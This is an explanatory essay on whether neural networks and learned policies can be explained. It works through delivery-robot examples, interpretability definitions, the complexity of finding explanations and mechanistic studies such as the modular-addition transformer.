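# Can neural networks and learned policies be explained, and do model-based and logic-based systems explain themselves?

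## What does it mean to explain an AI system, and what kinds of system are compared?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Much of it concerns neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that a training program has fitted to data. A network's engineers can look up every number and still be unable to say why it labelled a tumour malignant or sent a robot left instead of right. Other AI systems work from facts, rules or a description of the world that somebody wrote down. A long-standing claim is that these systems need no separate explanation because anyone can follow their reasoning. How far these views are correct depends partly on what "explaining" a system means, and researchers use the term in several ways.

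Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traces the wish for explanations to a gap between what training measures and what people want. Models are trained to predict correctly on data like the data already collected, but a hospital or a court cares about more than that. Lipton cites a model of pneumonia deaths, from Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a lower risk of dying for patients with asthma than for other patients. This matched the records because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given those patients less of the care that had kept their risk low, and the model's accuracy score would not have shown the problem.

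### How a neural network computes and learns

A neural network consists of neurons, each of which is a small function. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and another number called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write this as ν(x) = σ(w·x + b), where x is the inputs, w the weights, b the bias and σ the activation function. When σ is a threshold, the neuron switches on if the sum is above zero and stays off otherwise.

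Suppose a single neuron decides whether a delivery robot drives on to its customer or goes back to recharge. The neuron computes 0.05 × battery percentage − 0.4 × distance in km − 1, and the robot drives on if the result is above zero. With 60% charge and 4 km to go, the result is 3 − 1.6 − 1 = 0.4, so the robot drives on. With 40% charge and the same distance, it is 2 − 1.6 − 1 = −0.6, so the robot recharges.

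In a network, the outputs of some neurons serve as inputs to others. The common feedforward kind arranges neurons in layers, each of which takes its inputs only from the layer before. The whole network is then a composition of functions, one per layer, each of which multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds the biases, and applies σ. Given the weights, a person could in principle compute every intermediate number by hand, but the largest networks have many billions of parameters, compared with three (two weights and a bias) for the robot's neuron.

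To set these parameters, engineers collect example inputs with the outputs they want, choose a loss function that measures how far an actual output is from the wanted one, and let a program adjust the parameters until the average loss is small. Suppose the wanted score for 60% and 4 km is 1, but the neuron gives 0.4. (Training has to use the raw score here because a hard threshold has no useful slope.) If the loss is the squared difference, it is 0.36. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter: −72 for the battery weight, −4.8 for the distance weight and −1.2 for the bias. Gradient descent moves each parameter slightly against its gradient. With a step size of 0.00001, the battery weight goes from 0.05 to 0.05072, the score rises to about 0.44 and the loss falls to about 0.31.

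For deep networks, backpropagation efficiently computes the gradient for all parameters at once, and training repeats the gradient step many times over many examples. Training doesn't depend on whether a weight corresponds to anything people have a word for. A weight has its value because that value helped to lower the loss. Other values would often have worked equally well because, as Petersen and Zech point out, networks in practice typically have more parameters than training examples.

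### Reinforcement learning

Training of this sort needs a list of right answers, and for many tasks nobody has one. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead. In the standard set-up, summarised in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), an agent in some state takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a number, the reward. For the delivery robot, the state could be the battery charge and the distance, the actions could be driving on and recharging, and the reward could be 1 for a completed delivery and −1 for a flat battery on the road. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, so the robot's neuron is a tiny policy.

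A good policy maximizes the expected return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives in 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives in 17, so the quicker route scores higher. The value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a certain policy from there on. A variant, Q(s, a), gives the expected return for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

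Q-learning estimates the best achievable Q by trial and error. After each action, it moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose the estimate for driving on is 0.5, the action brings no reward, and the best action in the new state has an estimate of 0.8. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.5), or about 0.53. A table can store these estimates when there are few states. There are far too many possible camera images for a table, so a neural network replaces it or represents the policy directly, and the policy is then a fitted function like any other network.

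### Functions and models

Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, calls systems of this kind function-based AI. This approach fits a function from inputs to outputs to data, then performs the task by evaluating it. Model-based AI explicitly represents knowledge about the domain and reasons with it, mainly using logic and probability. To find a dog in a hat in a photograph, a function-based system maps pixels to labels, whereas a model-based system would need knowledge about dogs and hats.

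Darwiche illustrates the difference with a balloon that raises a lever as it fills with air. A curve fitted to enough measurements gives the lever's position for any amount of air, which is sufficient for some purposes. But the curve doesn't describe the mechanism, so it can't explain why the lever fails to rise in proportion to the air, or what would happen if someone pinched the balloon. In another example, which Darwiche takes from Judea Pearl, a list of left and right turns gets a driver to the destination until a road is closed, while a driver with a map can find another route. Because courts and patients need answers to "why?", Darwiche considers it a serious fault of functions that, unlike models, they can't provide such answers.

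That "cannot" is a little too strong, because we can use a function to answer what-if questions about its own inputs, for example by changing the battery reading and computing again. This doesn't work for pinching the balloon, because the pinch is not an input and no part of the curve corresponds to the rubber.

Many systems combine the two approaches. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players, used neural networks within a search through possible moves, and Darwiche treats it as one such combination. Logic-based systems, which derive conclusions from stated facts and rules by fixed inference steps, are mostly model-based, but a set of rules is not necessarily a model. Darwiche describes the expert systems of the 1980s, for example, as functions that people built out of rules.

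### One decision in four forms

The delivery robot's neuron can stand in for a large network and be compared with three other controllers. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, sends the robot to recharge if the battery is below 50% or the distance is above 6 km, and otherwise lets it drive on. A model contains two statements, that each kilometre uses 8% of the battery and that 10% must remain on arrival, and a program uses the model to predict the charge on arrival. A single rule applies the same condition directly. The robot drives on if battery − 8 × distance is at least 10, and otherwise recharges.

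| Battery, distance | Neuron (score) | Tree | Model (charge on arrival) | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 4 km | drive on (0.4) | drive on | drive on (28%) | drive on |
| 40%, 4 km | recharge (−0.6) | recharge | recharge (8%) | recharge |
| 60%, 5.5 km | recharge (−0.2) | drive on | drive on (16%) | drive on |

In the last row, the neuron gives a different answer from the other systems. Dividing its formula by 0.05 shows why. The robot drives on when the battery exceeds 8 × distance + 20, which is the rule the model would give with a reserve of 20% instead of 10%. Someone who knows about batteries may interpret the neuron this way, but nothing in it identifies the 8 as consumption or the 20 as a reserve. Its weights also do not show whether the extra caution came from cold days in the training data or from too few examples. In a network with millions of weights, even this simple algebra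 is infeasible.

A person can work out what the neuron would do in another situation and how strongly its score depends on each input. The tree also shows which test decided the outcome. At 40% charge it was the battery test, but the tree does not record why the threshold is 50%. At 55% charge and 5.9 km, the tree sends the robot off, although the model predicts that it would arrive with less than 8%. With the model, a person can find the reason for a decision (the robot would arrive with 8%, under the reserve), the range at 60% charge (6.25 km), and the effect of a change in the world. If a headwind raises consumption to 10% per kilometre, someone changes one number, and the decision for a 5.5 km trip at 60% charge becomes to recharge, because only 5% would remain. These answers depend on the model's consumption figure of 8% per kilometre. If the real figure is 9%, the model still explains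 its forecast clearly, but the forecast is wrong.

A person can use the rule to check which condition failed and by how much, and an inference program can combine it with other rules. Written only as arithmetic, however, the rule omits the statements about kilometres and reserves, so a reader needs an explanation of what the 8 and the 10 are for.

### When "model-based" means a learned model

The term "model-based" has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, which can cause confusion. Model-free methods estimate values or a policy directly from experience. Model-based methods use a model of how the environment responds to actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that this model may be known in advance or learned from data. Learned models are now usually neural networks, so a "model-based" agent may consist largely of fitted functions by Darwiche's standard.

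MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, plans with a model it has learned. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three networks. The first turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and computes a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The third computes a value and a policy from each hidden state. The program searches ahead using only these hidden states. It is trained only to get rewards, values and policies right, so a hidden state need not match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the board. MuZero still equalled AlphaZero, a program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. A delivery robot built this way might choose very well even if no number inside it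 represented its battery charge on arrival.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained versions of MuZero together with a decoder, a network that reconstructs the observation from the hidden state. The decoder reproduced the stones on a Go board accurately. In the Atari game Breakout, its images left out the ball and got worse the further ahead the model simulated. The program still played well because its search made up for the errors. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found that agents in newer systems also earned high reward on simple control tasks even though their learned models predicted badly only a few steps ahead. When they removed the reward, value and policy networks from one system, TD-MPC2, and planned with its learned dynamics alone, reward fell sharply on two tasks with camera input.

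Some of these models can be read. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, fitted simple linear readouts, called probes, to the internal states of two learned game simulators and recovered the positions of objects and the score. Shifting the internal states along the directions the probes had identified also changed the simulators' predictions, which suggests that the simulators use this information. But someone still has to build and check the probes, and a system that explained itself was supposed to make that work unnecessary.

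### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

Interpretability, in a broad sense, is the degree to which a person can understand how a system produces its outputs. A system is interpretable by construction if its designers meant people to read the form it runs in, as with the robot's tree, where the computer runs the same tests that a reader sees on the page. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained system that a separate method produces afterwards. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe the usual procedure, which is to take whichever trained model performs best and then analyse it either locally (which inputs contributed to a particular output) or globally.

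Whether a model is interpretable by construction or a surrogate depends more on how it is used than on its form. The tree is interpretable by construction if it steers the robot, but it is a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in, if the neuron steers the robot and an engineer uses the tree to explain it. A surrogate's answers may differ from the original's. The tree matches the neuron in two of the three cases in the table, a fidelity of two-thirds. In the remaining case, it would explain a decision to drive on that the neuron never made. Saulières uses the same distinction to classify explanations of learned policies.

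Post-hoc methods can explain a well-performing network without replacing it. Lipton remarks that people, too, are interpretable only in this way, since the process by which someone decides may differ from the process by which they later explain the decision. The danger is that an explanation may lack faithfulness, which is how well it reflects the computation that produced the output. Lipton mentions a system in which one model learns to play a game and another, trained on human players' explanations, learns to put the strategy into words. Those words may sound right and still misdescribe the agent. This risk has led Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, to argue for readable models from the start.

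### Lipton's senses of transparency

Lipton calls the understanding that comes from the system itself transparency, and distinguishes three senses of it. One is simulatability, which means that a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the output in a reasonable time. All four of the robot's controllers pass this test. A model that is too large fails it, and Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since a long enough list of rules is harder to follow than a small network. Size also depends on whether one counts the whole model or the steps in a single decision. A tree with twenty levels of tests can have over a million endpoints, though a single decision takes only twenty tests.

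Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. The model's 8% per kilometre has such a meaning, but the neuron's 0.05 is less meaningful than it seems, because multiplying all three parameters by ten leaves every decision unchanged. Even the sign of a weight can be unstable. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure, for instance whether one can prove that training will settle on a single solution. One can prove this for linear models, but in general not for deep networks.

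Later writers have not kept to Lipton's definitions. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019) treat the three as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That does not follow from Lipton's wording. If the neuron's inputs are renamed x₁ and x₂, anyone can still do the sum without knowing what any part of it means. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses algorithmic transparency to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Read literally, that definition would include any network with published weights, but deep networks are Lipton's own example of models that lack algorithmic transparency.

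The words "interpretable" and "explainable" also lack agreed definitions. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) lists definitions from thirteen works. Tim Miller equates the two terms. Christoph Molnar treats explainability as the stronger one, which requires both interpretability and some additional context. For Rudin, an explanation is a separate model that is supposed to copy most of what a black box does. By that definition no system could explain itself, although the robot's tree would be interpretable and so wouldn't need an explanation. David Broniatowski defines an explanation as an accurate description of the mechanism behind an output. The tree, the model and the rule would fit that definition fairly well, but a complete printout of a network's weights might too. Nicholas Berente and colleagues tie interpretability to the particular reader,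 so the robot's rule could be interpretable to the engineer who wrote it but opaque to the customer waiting for the parcel.

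## Is there a reason in principle why a neural network could not be explained?

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can look up all its weights and follow every step of its arithmetic. Physicists have to worry that their equations don't match the objects they study, but this problem doesn't arise for networks because, as Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, they consist entirely of mathematics and code. Nguyen thinks the difficulty is in understanding them. A printout of the weights describes a network accurately but nobody can use it, while a short explanation such as "It looks for dark patches with ragged edges" is usable but may be false. The dispute is about whether an explanation can be short, true and usable at once, and whether anyone could find it.

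Explaining how a network works is different from explaining the things it classifies. Holmberg (2022), in *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, argues that a scientific explanation needs a theory with at least one law. Training a network provides neither, so a network that labels a photograph "tiger" cannot itself give a scientific explanation of the label. Darwiche makes a similar complaint about fitted curves. But an engineer who wants to know how the network arrives at "tiger" doesn't need it to contain a theory of tigers.

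There are four reasons to doubt that an engineer will succeed in explaining a neural network. The function the network computes may be too irregular to summarise, it may depend on quantities for which people have no concepts, several incompatible explanations may fit it equally well, and finding an explanation may take too long.

### Functions with no short description

Most functions have no short description. Ten yes-or-no inputs can occur in 1,024 combinations, so a table giving a yes-or-no output for each combination takes 1,024 bits, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables. Fewer than one in eight million of them can be described in 1,000 bits or less, because there are far fewer descriptions of that length than there are tables.

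Networks can learn functions of this kind. In *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, Elton (2020) describes a 2016 experiment in which networks memorised random labels for photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. No account of those networks' answers could be much shorter than the list of labels. A network in practical use must have learned some regularity, because it also gets most new cases right, and a memorised list of random labels would not help with those. Even the shortest description of that regularity could still be very long.

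Elton thinks there is usually a reason in principle why a neural network could not be explained. As networks grow, their error on new data first falls, then rises, and then falls again past a certain size. Elton takes this as a sign that large networks interpolate smoothly between their training examples. In one illustration, a model fitted to noisy points along a parabola passes through the points without extracting the rule that y grows with x². It would have fitted a curve that suddenly turned into a sine wave just as easily. Describing such a fit accurately more or less requires listing the points. Elton also cites a 2019 finding that even heavily compressed models need at least 100,000 parameters to do well on ImageNet.

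The parabola shows that a network can work this way, but not that all networks do. Researchers at OpenAI have since traced a curve detector through the weights of an image network, and a curve detector is the sort of general feature that Elton doubted networks extract. Nguyen notes that current systems solve research-level mathematics problems but may also say that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Filling gaps between neighbouring examples does not easily explain the mathematics, although the error is what one would expect from a function without a single general rule for comparing numbers. The 100,000 parameters come to about a hundred for each of the 1,000 categories in the standard ImageNet task. Nobody could keep them all in mind, but a reference work can be much longer and still be useful to someone who looks up one entry.

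A short description may also fail to explain anything. Elton points out that one can account for a network by its data, architecture, learning rule and objective, much as biologists account for an animal's behaviour by evolution. Apart from the data, this description may fit on a few pages. Together with the data and the random starting values, it determines the network exactly, but a patient who asks why the network classified a tumour as malignant learns nothing from it.

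### Rewriting a network as a decision tree

Every network in a large family has an exact account in a familiar form. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the delivery robot's controller has two ReLU neurons. One computes the shortfall, which is how many percentage points the battery is below 60%, or zero if it isn't below. The other computes the excess, which is how many kilometres the trip is beyond 2 km, or zero if it isn't beyond. The robot drives on if its score, 3 − 0.1 × shortfall − excess, is above zero.

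Each neuron is either on or off, and once we know which, the rest is a plain linear formula. Two yes-or-no tests therefore reproduce the network exactly:

| Battery | Distance | Score | The robot drives on if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 2 km or less | 3 | always |
| 60% or more | over 2 km | 5 − distance | the distance is under 5 km |
| under 60% | 2 km or less | 0.1 × battery − 3 | the battery is above 30% |
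| under 60% | over 2 km | 0.1 × battery − distance − 1 | the battery is above 10 × distance + 10 |

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has the same output as some tree of this kind on every possible input, which confirms an observation Aytekin made in 2022. In *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, Seidel and Borghoff (2025) describe a step-by-step procedure for deriving such trees and a prototype that handles feedforward networks and convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. They present the trees as a way to make a network's inner workings transparent.

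That is true for the robot's controller, but the tree grows very quickly. Two neurons give up to four on-off patterns, each with its own formula, and 300 neurons give up to about 10⁹⁰. Not every pattern has to occur. With only two inputs, 300 neurons in a single layer produce at most 45,151 patterns, but an image has thousands of inputs, so this lower limit doesn't apply. The tests are also harder to read than those in an ordinary tree. Each of the robot's tests happens to involve only one input, but a typical test in an image network is whether a weighted sum of many pixels is above zero.

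A single decision follows one path through the tree, with one test per neuron. The formula at the end of the path is exactly right for that input, but may not be right after a small change to the image. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* also treats the tests as statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which turns the network into a set of logical formulas. These formulas are an extreme example of Lipton's point that rule systems are not intrinsically interpretable.

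### Concepts people lack

Even a short explanation is useless if its terms mean nothing to the reader. Elton describes a network trained to find the L1 vertebra in CT scans. A radiologist looks down the spine for the last vertebra with ribs and takes the one below it. Because the network was brittle, Elton suspected that it relied on something else, such as a bright object just above the kidneys. That would be a poor method, but we could still describe it in words. Other networks may use features that we have no words for. Elton cites evidence that image networks depend heavily on "non-robust" features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that small changes to an image can disrupt.

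However, people can learn new concepts. If a pattern inside a network has no name, researchers can give it one, find out which inputs produce it, and measure how the output changes when they remove it. Geneticists studied genes in much the same way for decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. The method fails if a pattern has too many conditions and exceptions for anyone to take in, but then the problem is again the length of the description, not the unfamiliarity of the concept.

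It also matters which parts of a network one tries to interpret. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) observes that single neurons do simple arithmetic but are often poor units for interpretation, because one can't tell what a neuron contributes to the network by looking at it alone. Researchers therefore look for larger patterns whose contribution they can identify.

Whether understandable patterns will always turn up is an open question. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to find the causal mechanisms inside networks. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, but that the field can succeed only if a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true. Successes with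 particular networks support such a conjecture but don't show that it will hold for other networks.

### Several accounts of the same network

Two programs can give the same answers but work differently. Suppose one delivery program computes the charge on arrival, battery − 8 × distance, and drives on if the result is at least 10. Another computes the range, (battery − 10) / 8, and drives on if the trip is no longer than that. They make the same decision for every trip. An engineer can still tell them apart by running each on a 2 km trip at 60% charge and replacing its intermediate result with the one it computes for a 7 km trip at the same charge. The first program's result becomes 4%, so it recharges, while the second's stays at 6.25 km, so it drives on.

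Causal abstraction applies this test to networks. Researchers propose an algorithm the network might be using and look for the internal values that correspond to each step. They then swap those values between inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that give the predicted result is called the interchange-intervention accuracy. This method requires a map from the network's internal numbers to the algorithm's variables, and most studies allow only linear maps, which use weighted sums.

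Without such a limit, the test cannot show which algorithm a network uses. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, some map will match any network perfectly to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal values, so those values still carry all the information in the input. A powerful enough map can compute from them whatever intermediate result the algorithm requires. A researcher would then credit the network with a computation that the map had done.

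The experiments support this. Sutter and colleagues tested untrained language models with random weights on completing sentences such as "After Anna and Ben left the office, Ben gave the keys to". Their maps matched these models to an algorithm for the task with 100% accuracy. They also found near-perfect matches for small trained models that couldn't do the task. In an earlier study with linear maps, a network's first layer had been the easiest to match to the proposed algorithms, but this pattern disappeared when Sutter and colleagues used more powerful maps.

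Limiting the maps to linear ones avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they sometimes don't. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. But they also found that simpler maps became enough for a perfect match as training went on, so a map's complexity seems to reflect a real difference between a network that has learned a task and one that hasn't.

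Other work finds several explanations of the same network even under ordinary restrictions. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that many algorithms can match the same network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can find different circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, depending on how they do the analysis, partly because they must decide beforehand what counts as the smallest unit.

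How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If an engineer wants to know what a network will do when someone changes a certain internal value, any explanation that correctly predicts the effects of such changes will serve. But the evidence may not be able to settle which algorithm the network "really" uses. A good fit between a network and an appealing explanation is therefore weak evidence until someone has tried to fit rival explanations with the same tools, though this doesn't show that networks have no explanation.

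Retraining is a separate complication, because an explanation of one version of a network may not apply to its replacement. Elton describes a study of networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The networks were equally accurate, but their visual explanations differed between training runs, even when only the random starting weights had changed. More than one of these explanations could be right, because the runs produced different networks.

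### The time it takes to find an explanation

An explanation might exist and still take too long to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem by treating explanations as answers to exact questions about models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. One such answer is the minimum change required, which is the smallest number of inputs that must be flipped to change the output. Another is a sufficient reason, which is a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. In the paper's example, an automated journal rejects a submission. "It has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points" is a sufficient reason if the journal would reject every submission with those two features.

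Both questions are easy to answer for a linear classifier, which is a single neuron with a threshold. Suppose a robot adds 4 points for a full battery, 3 for a nearby customer and 1 for a dry road, and drives on if the total is at least 3.5. When all three hold, the total is 8. The full battery alone is a sufficient reason, because its 4 points are enough even if the other two conditions are false. Changing the decision requires flipping two inputs, for example the battery and the customer, which leaves 1 point. In general, a program can rank the inputs by how much they contribute to the current output and go through them in order, starting with the largest.

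In a multilayer network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so no such ranking works. Complexity theory describes how computing time grows with the size of a problem in the worst case. For an easy problem, it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, which is called polynomial time. A problem is in the class NP if a program can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Theorists generally assume that no such method exists, and the results below depend on this assumption. For coNP-complete problems, a program can instead quickly check that the answer is no, because a single counterexample proves it.

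The class Σ₂ᵖ lies above these. Its hardest problems would have no fast solution even for someone who could instantly solve every problem in NP. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a network's output belongs to this class because a program has to search through sets of inputs and, for each set, check that no combination of values for the remaining inputs would change the output. Problems marked #P-complete require an exact count, here of the ways to fill in the unknown inputs that lead to a yes. Theorists believe that these problems are harder still.

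Barceló and colleagues compared networks with linear classifiers and with decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches may rejoin:

| Question | Decision diagram | Linear classifier | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the minimum change required? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
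| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions give a yes? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

On the whole, this supports the common view that networks are harder to explain. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds a similar ordering for statements of the form "the answer would be the same even if these inputs were different". Barceló and colleagues also found that, under a further assumption and with limited weight precision, the minimum change is harder to find in 36-layer networks than in 6-layer ones.

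But the simpler models don't always do better. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for an ordinary decision tree. The path a decision follows is always a sufficient reason, but it may include unnecessary tests. Counting completions exactly is as hard for linear classifiers as for networks, although a program can quickly approximate the count for a linear classifier and, on the usual assumptions, not for a network. Networks are hard partly because they can imitate any logical formula, which Barceló and colleagues prove and use in their other proofs. An arbitrary logical formula can therefore raise the same difficulties.

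These are worst-case results, and they may not describe a typical network. A question that is hard in general can also be easy to answer for a small model. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are about a million cases, and a computer can check them all. Barceló and colleagues call for a finer analysis of what makes models hard to explain in practice, and don't claim that computing time is the definitive measure of interpretability.

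### One decision or the whole model

The questions in the table mostly concern a single decision. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares them with questions about a model's behaviour as a whole. A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs that always determines the output, whatever the values of the other inputs. It can be harder or easier to find than the reason for one decision, depending on the type of model. For linear classifiers the problem gets harder, going from polynomial time to coNP-complete. It gets easier for decision diagrams, from NP-complete to polynomial time, and for neural networks, from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to coNP-complete.

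A single decision can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient reasons, which are sets of facts that guarantee the decision and from which nothing can be left out. Take a bank that approves every applicant who passes at least 10 of 20 checks. For someone who passes all 20, any 10 of them form a minimal reason, so there are 184,756. All of these reasons are true, and they don't contradict one another. The bank's rule fits in one sentence, so networks are not the only systems whose decisions have many correct explanations. Bassan and colleagues proved that the model as a whole has exactly one minimal reason, which for the bank is the full set of 20 checks.

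A program can find this set by starting with all the inputs, checking them one at a time in any order, and dropping each one that turns out not to matter. For a network, this takes only one run of a verification tool per input, though each run may be slow. For an image network, the set might include nearly every pixel, and people would learn little from it. But for a model that decides on loans, it would show whether the applicant's gender can ever affect the outcome.

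Questions about a network's internal parts are hard too. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied the search for circuits, which are groups of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. They found that most versions of the problem are intractable, even for shallow networks, and that many are also hard to solve approximately. But some versions are tractable. For example, a program can efficiently find "quasi-minimal" circuits, which need not be the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose their questions more carefully rather than give up.

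### Networks as mechanisms

Rabiza argues that neural networks can be explained the way biologists explain cells and brains, by describing the mechanism behind a behaviour. Researchers divide the system into parts and operations, find out which part performs which operation, and sometimes put the pieces back together in a working model. In an image network, early layers may respond to edges and later layers to more complex shapes, and the last layers then turn the result into a score for each label. Such a description has to stop at some level of detail, just as an explanation of a heartbeat stops before particle physics, and Rabiza says that practical interests determine where.

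This argument is a good answer to the view that networks are the wrong kind of thing to explain. Networks may be easier to study than living tissue, since a researcher can record every internal value, change any of them and repeat the run exactly. But the argument doesn't guarantee that a given network will divide into parts with separate functions. If every part affects every behaviour, a researcher can still divide the network into parts, but describing them will take about as long as describing the whole network.

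People often don't need an explanation of the whole network. They can answer many what-if questions by running it again with one input changed, however large it is. A hospital with a model like the pneumonia predictor could rerun the model with the asthma entry changed for each patient and see that asthma lowers the predicted risk, without explaining how the model handles the other inputs.

Some questions require a complete account of the network, such as whether any input could make a robot keep driving with an empty battery. A partial account can reveal such an input, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. Ruling out the failure requires covering every possible input, which is also why checking a sufficient reason in a network is coNP-complete.

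## How much of a trained network has been explained so far?

Researchers have explained a few tiny networks almost completely. For the large language models in everyday use, they can describe many of the parts, but not how those parts together produce most of the models' behavior.

### A network that adds by rotating

The best-known success concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Eight hours after 7 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, because the clock starts again at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do such sums on a "clock" with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, where 60 + 70 is 17 because 130 is 17 more than 113.

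The network was a small transformer, the kind of network that today's language models use. It had one layer with 512 neurons and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but failed on the others, so it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late learning "grokking".

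Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what the network had learned. It places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For a given frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of a × k × 360°/113, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. It then combines the values for the two angles, x and y, in a way that closely approximates two formulas from school trigonometry:

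cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

Finally, it scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the two angles coincide.

For 60 + 70 with k = 14, each step of 1 is a turn of 44.6° around the circle. After we remove the full turns, 60 is at 156.1° and 70 is at 242.1°. Their cosines are −0.91 and −0.47, and their sines are 0.41 and −0.88. The first formula gives (−0.91 × −0.47) − (0.41 × −0.88), or about 0.79, and the second gives about 0.6. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is the angle for 17, so 17 gets a score of 1.

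One frequency is not enough to single out 17, because 25 sits only 3.2° away and scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At k = 35, for example, 17 and 25 are 172° apart, almost opposite each other. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 gets 5 and 25 gets only 1.4.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. It did slightly better than before when they removed all the other frequencies instead. Replacing the network's output scores with scores from the formula also reduced the loss on new sums, from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047. Both improvements suggest that the parts the explanation leaves out were noise.

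The account also explains the grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy on new sums. The network built up the circular method gradually while it still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy jumped once weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training, had removed those answers.

Even this explanation is limited, because networks trained with different settings have learned different circuits for the same sums, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of why training produces these waves in two-layer networks. Researchers have worked for three more years on a task that can be stated in one line, which suggests that a complete explanation takes a lot of work.

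### Using a proof to test an explanation

People can easily feel that they understand a network when they don't. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Anyone can prove a small network's accuracy by running it on every possible input, but someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with far fewer calculations.

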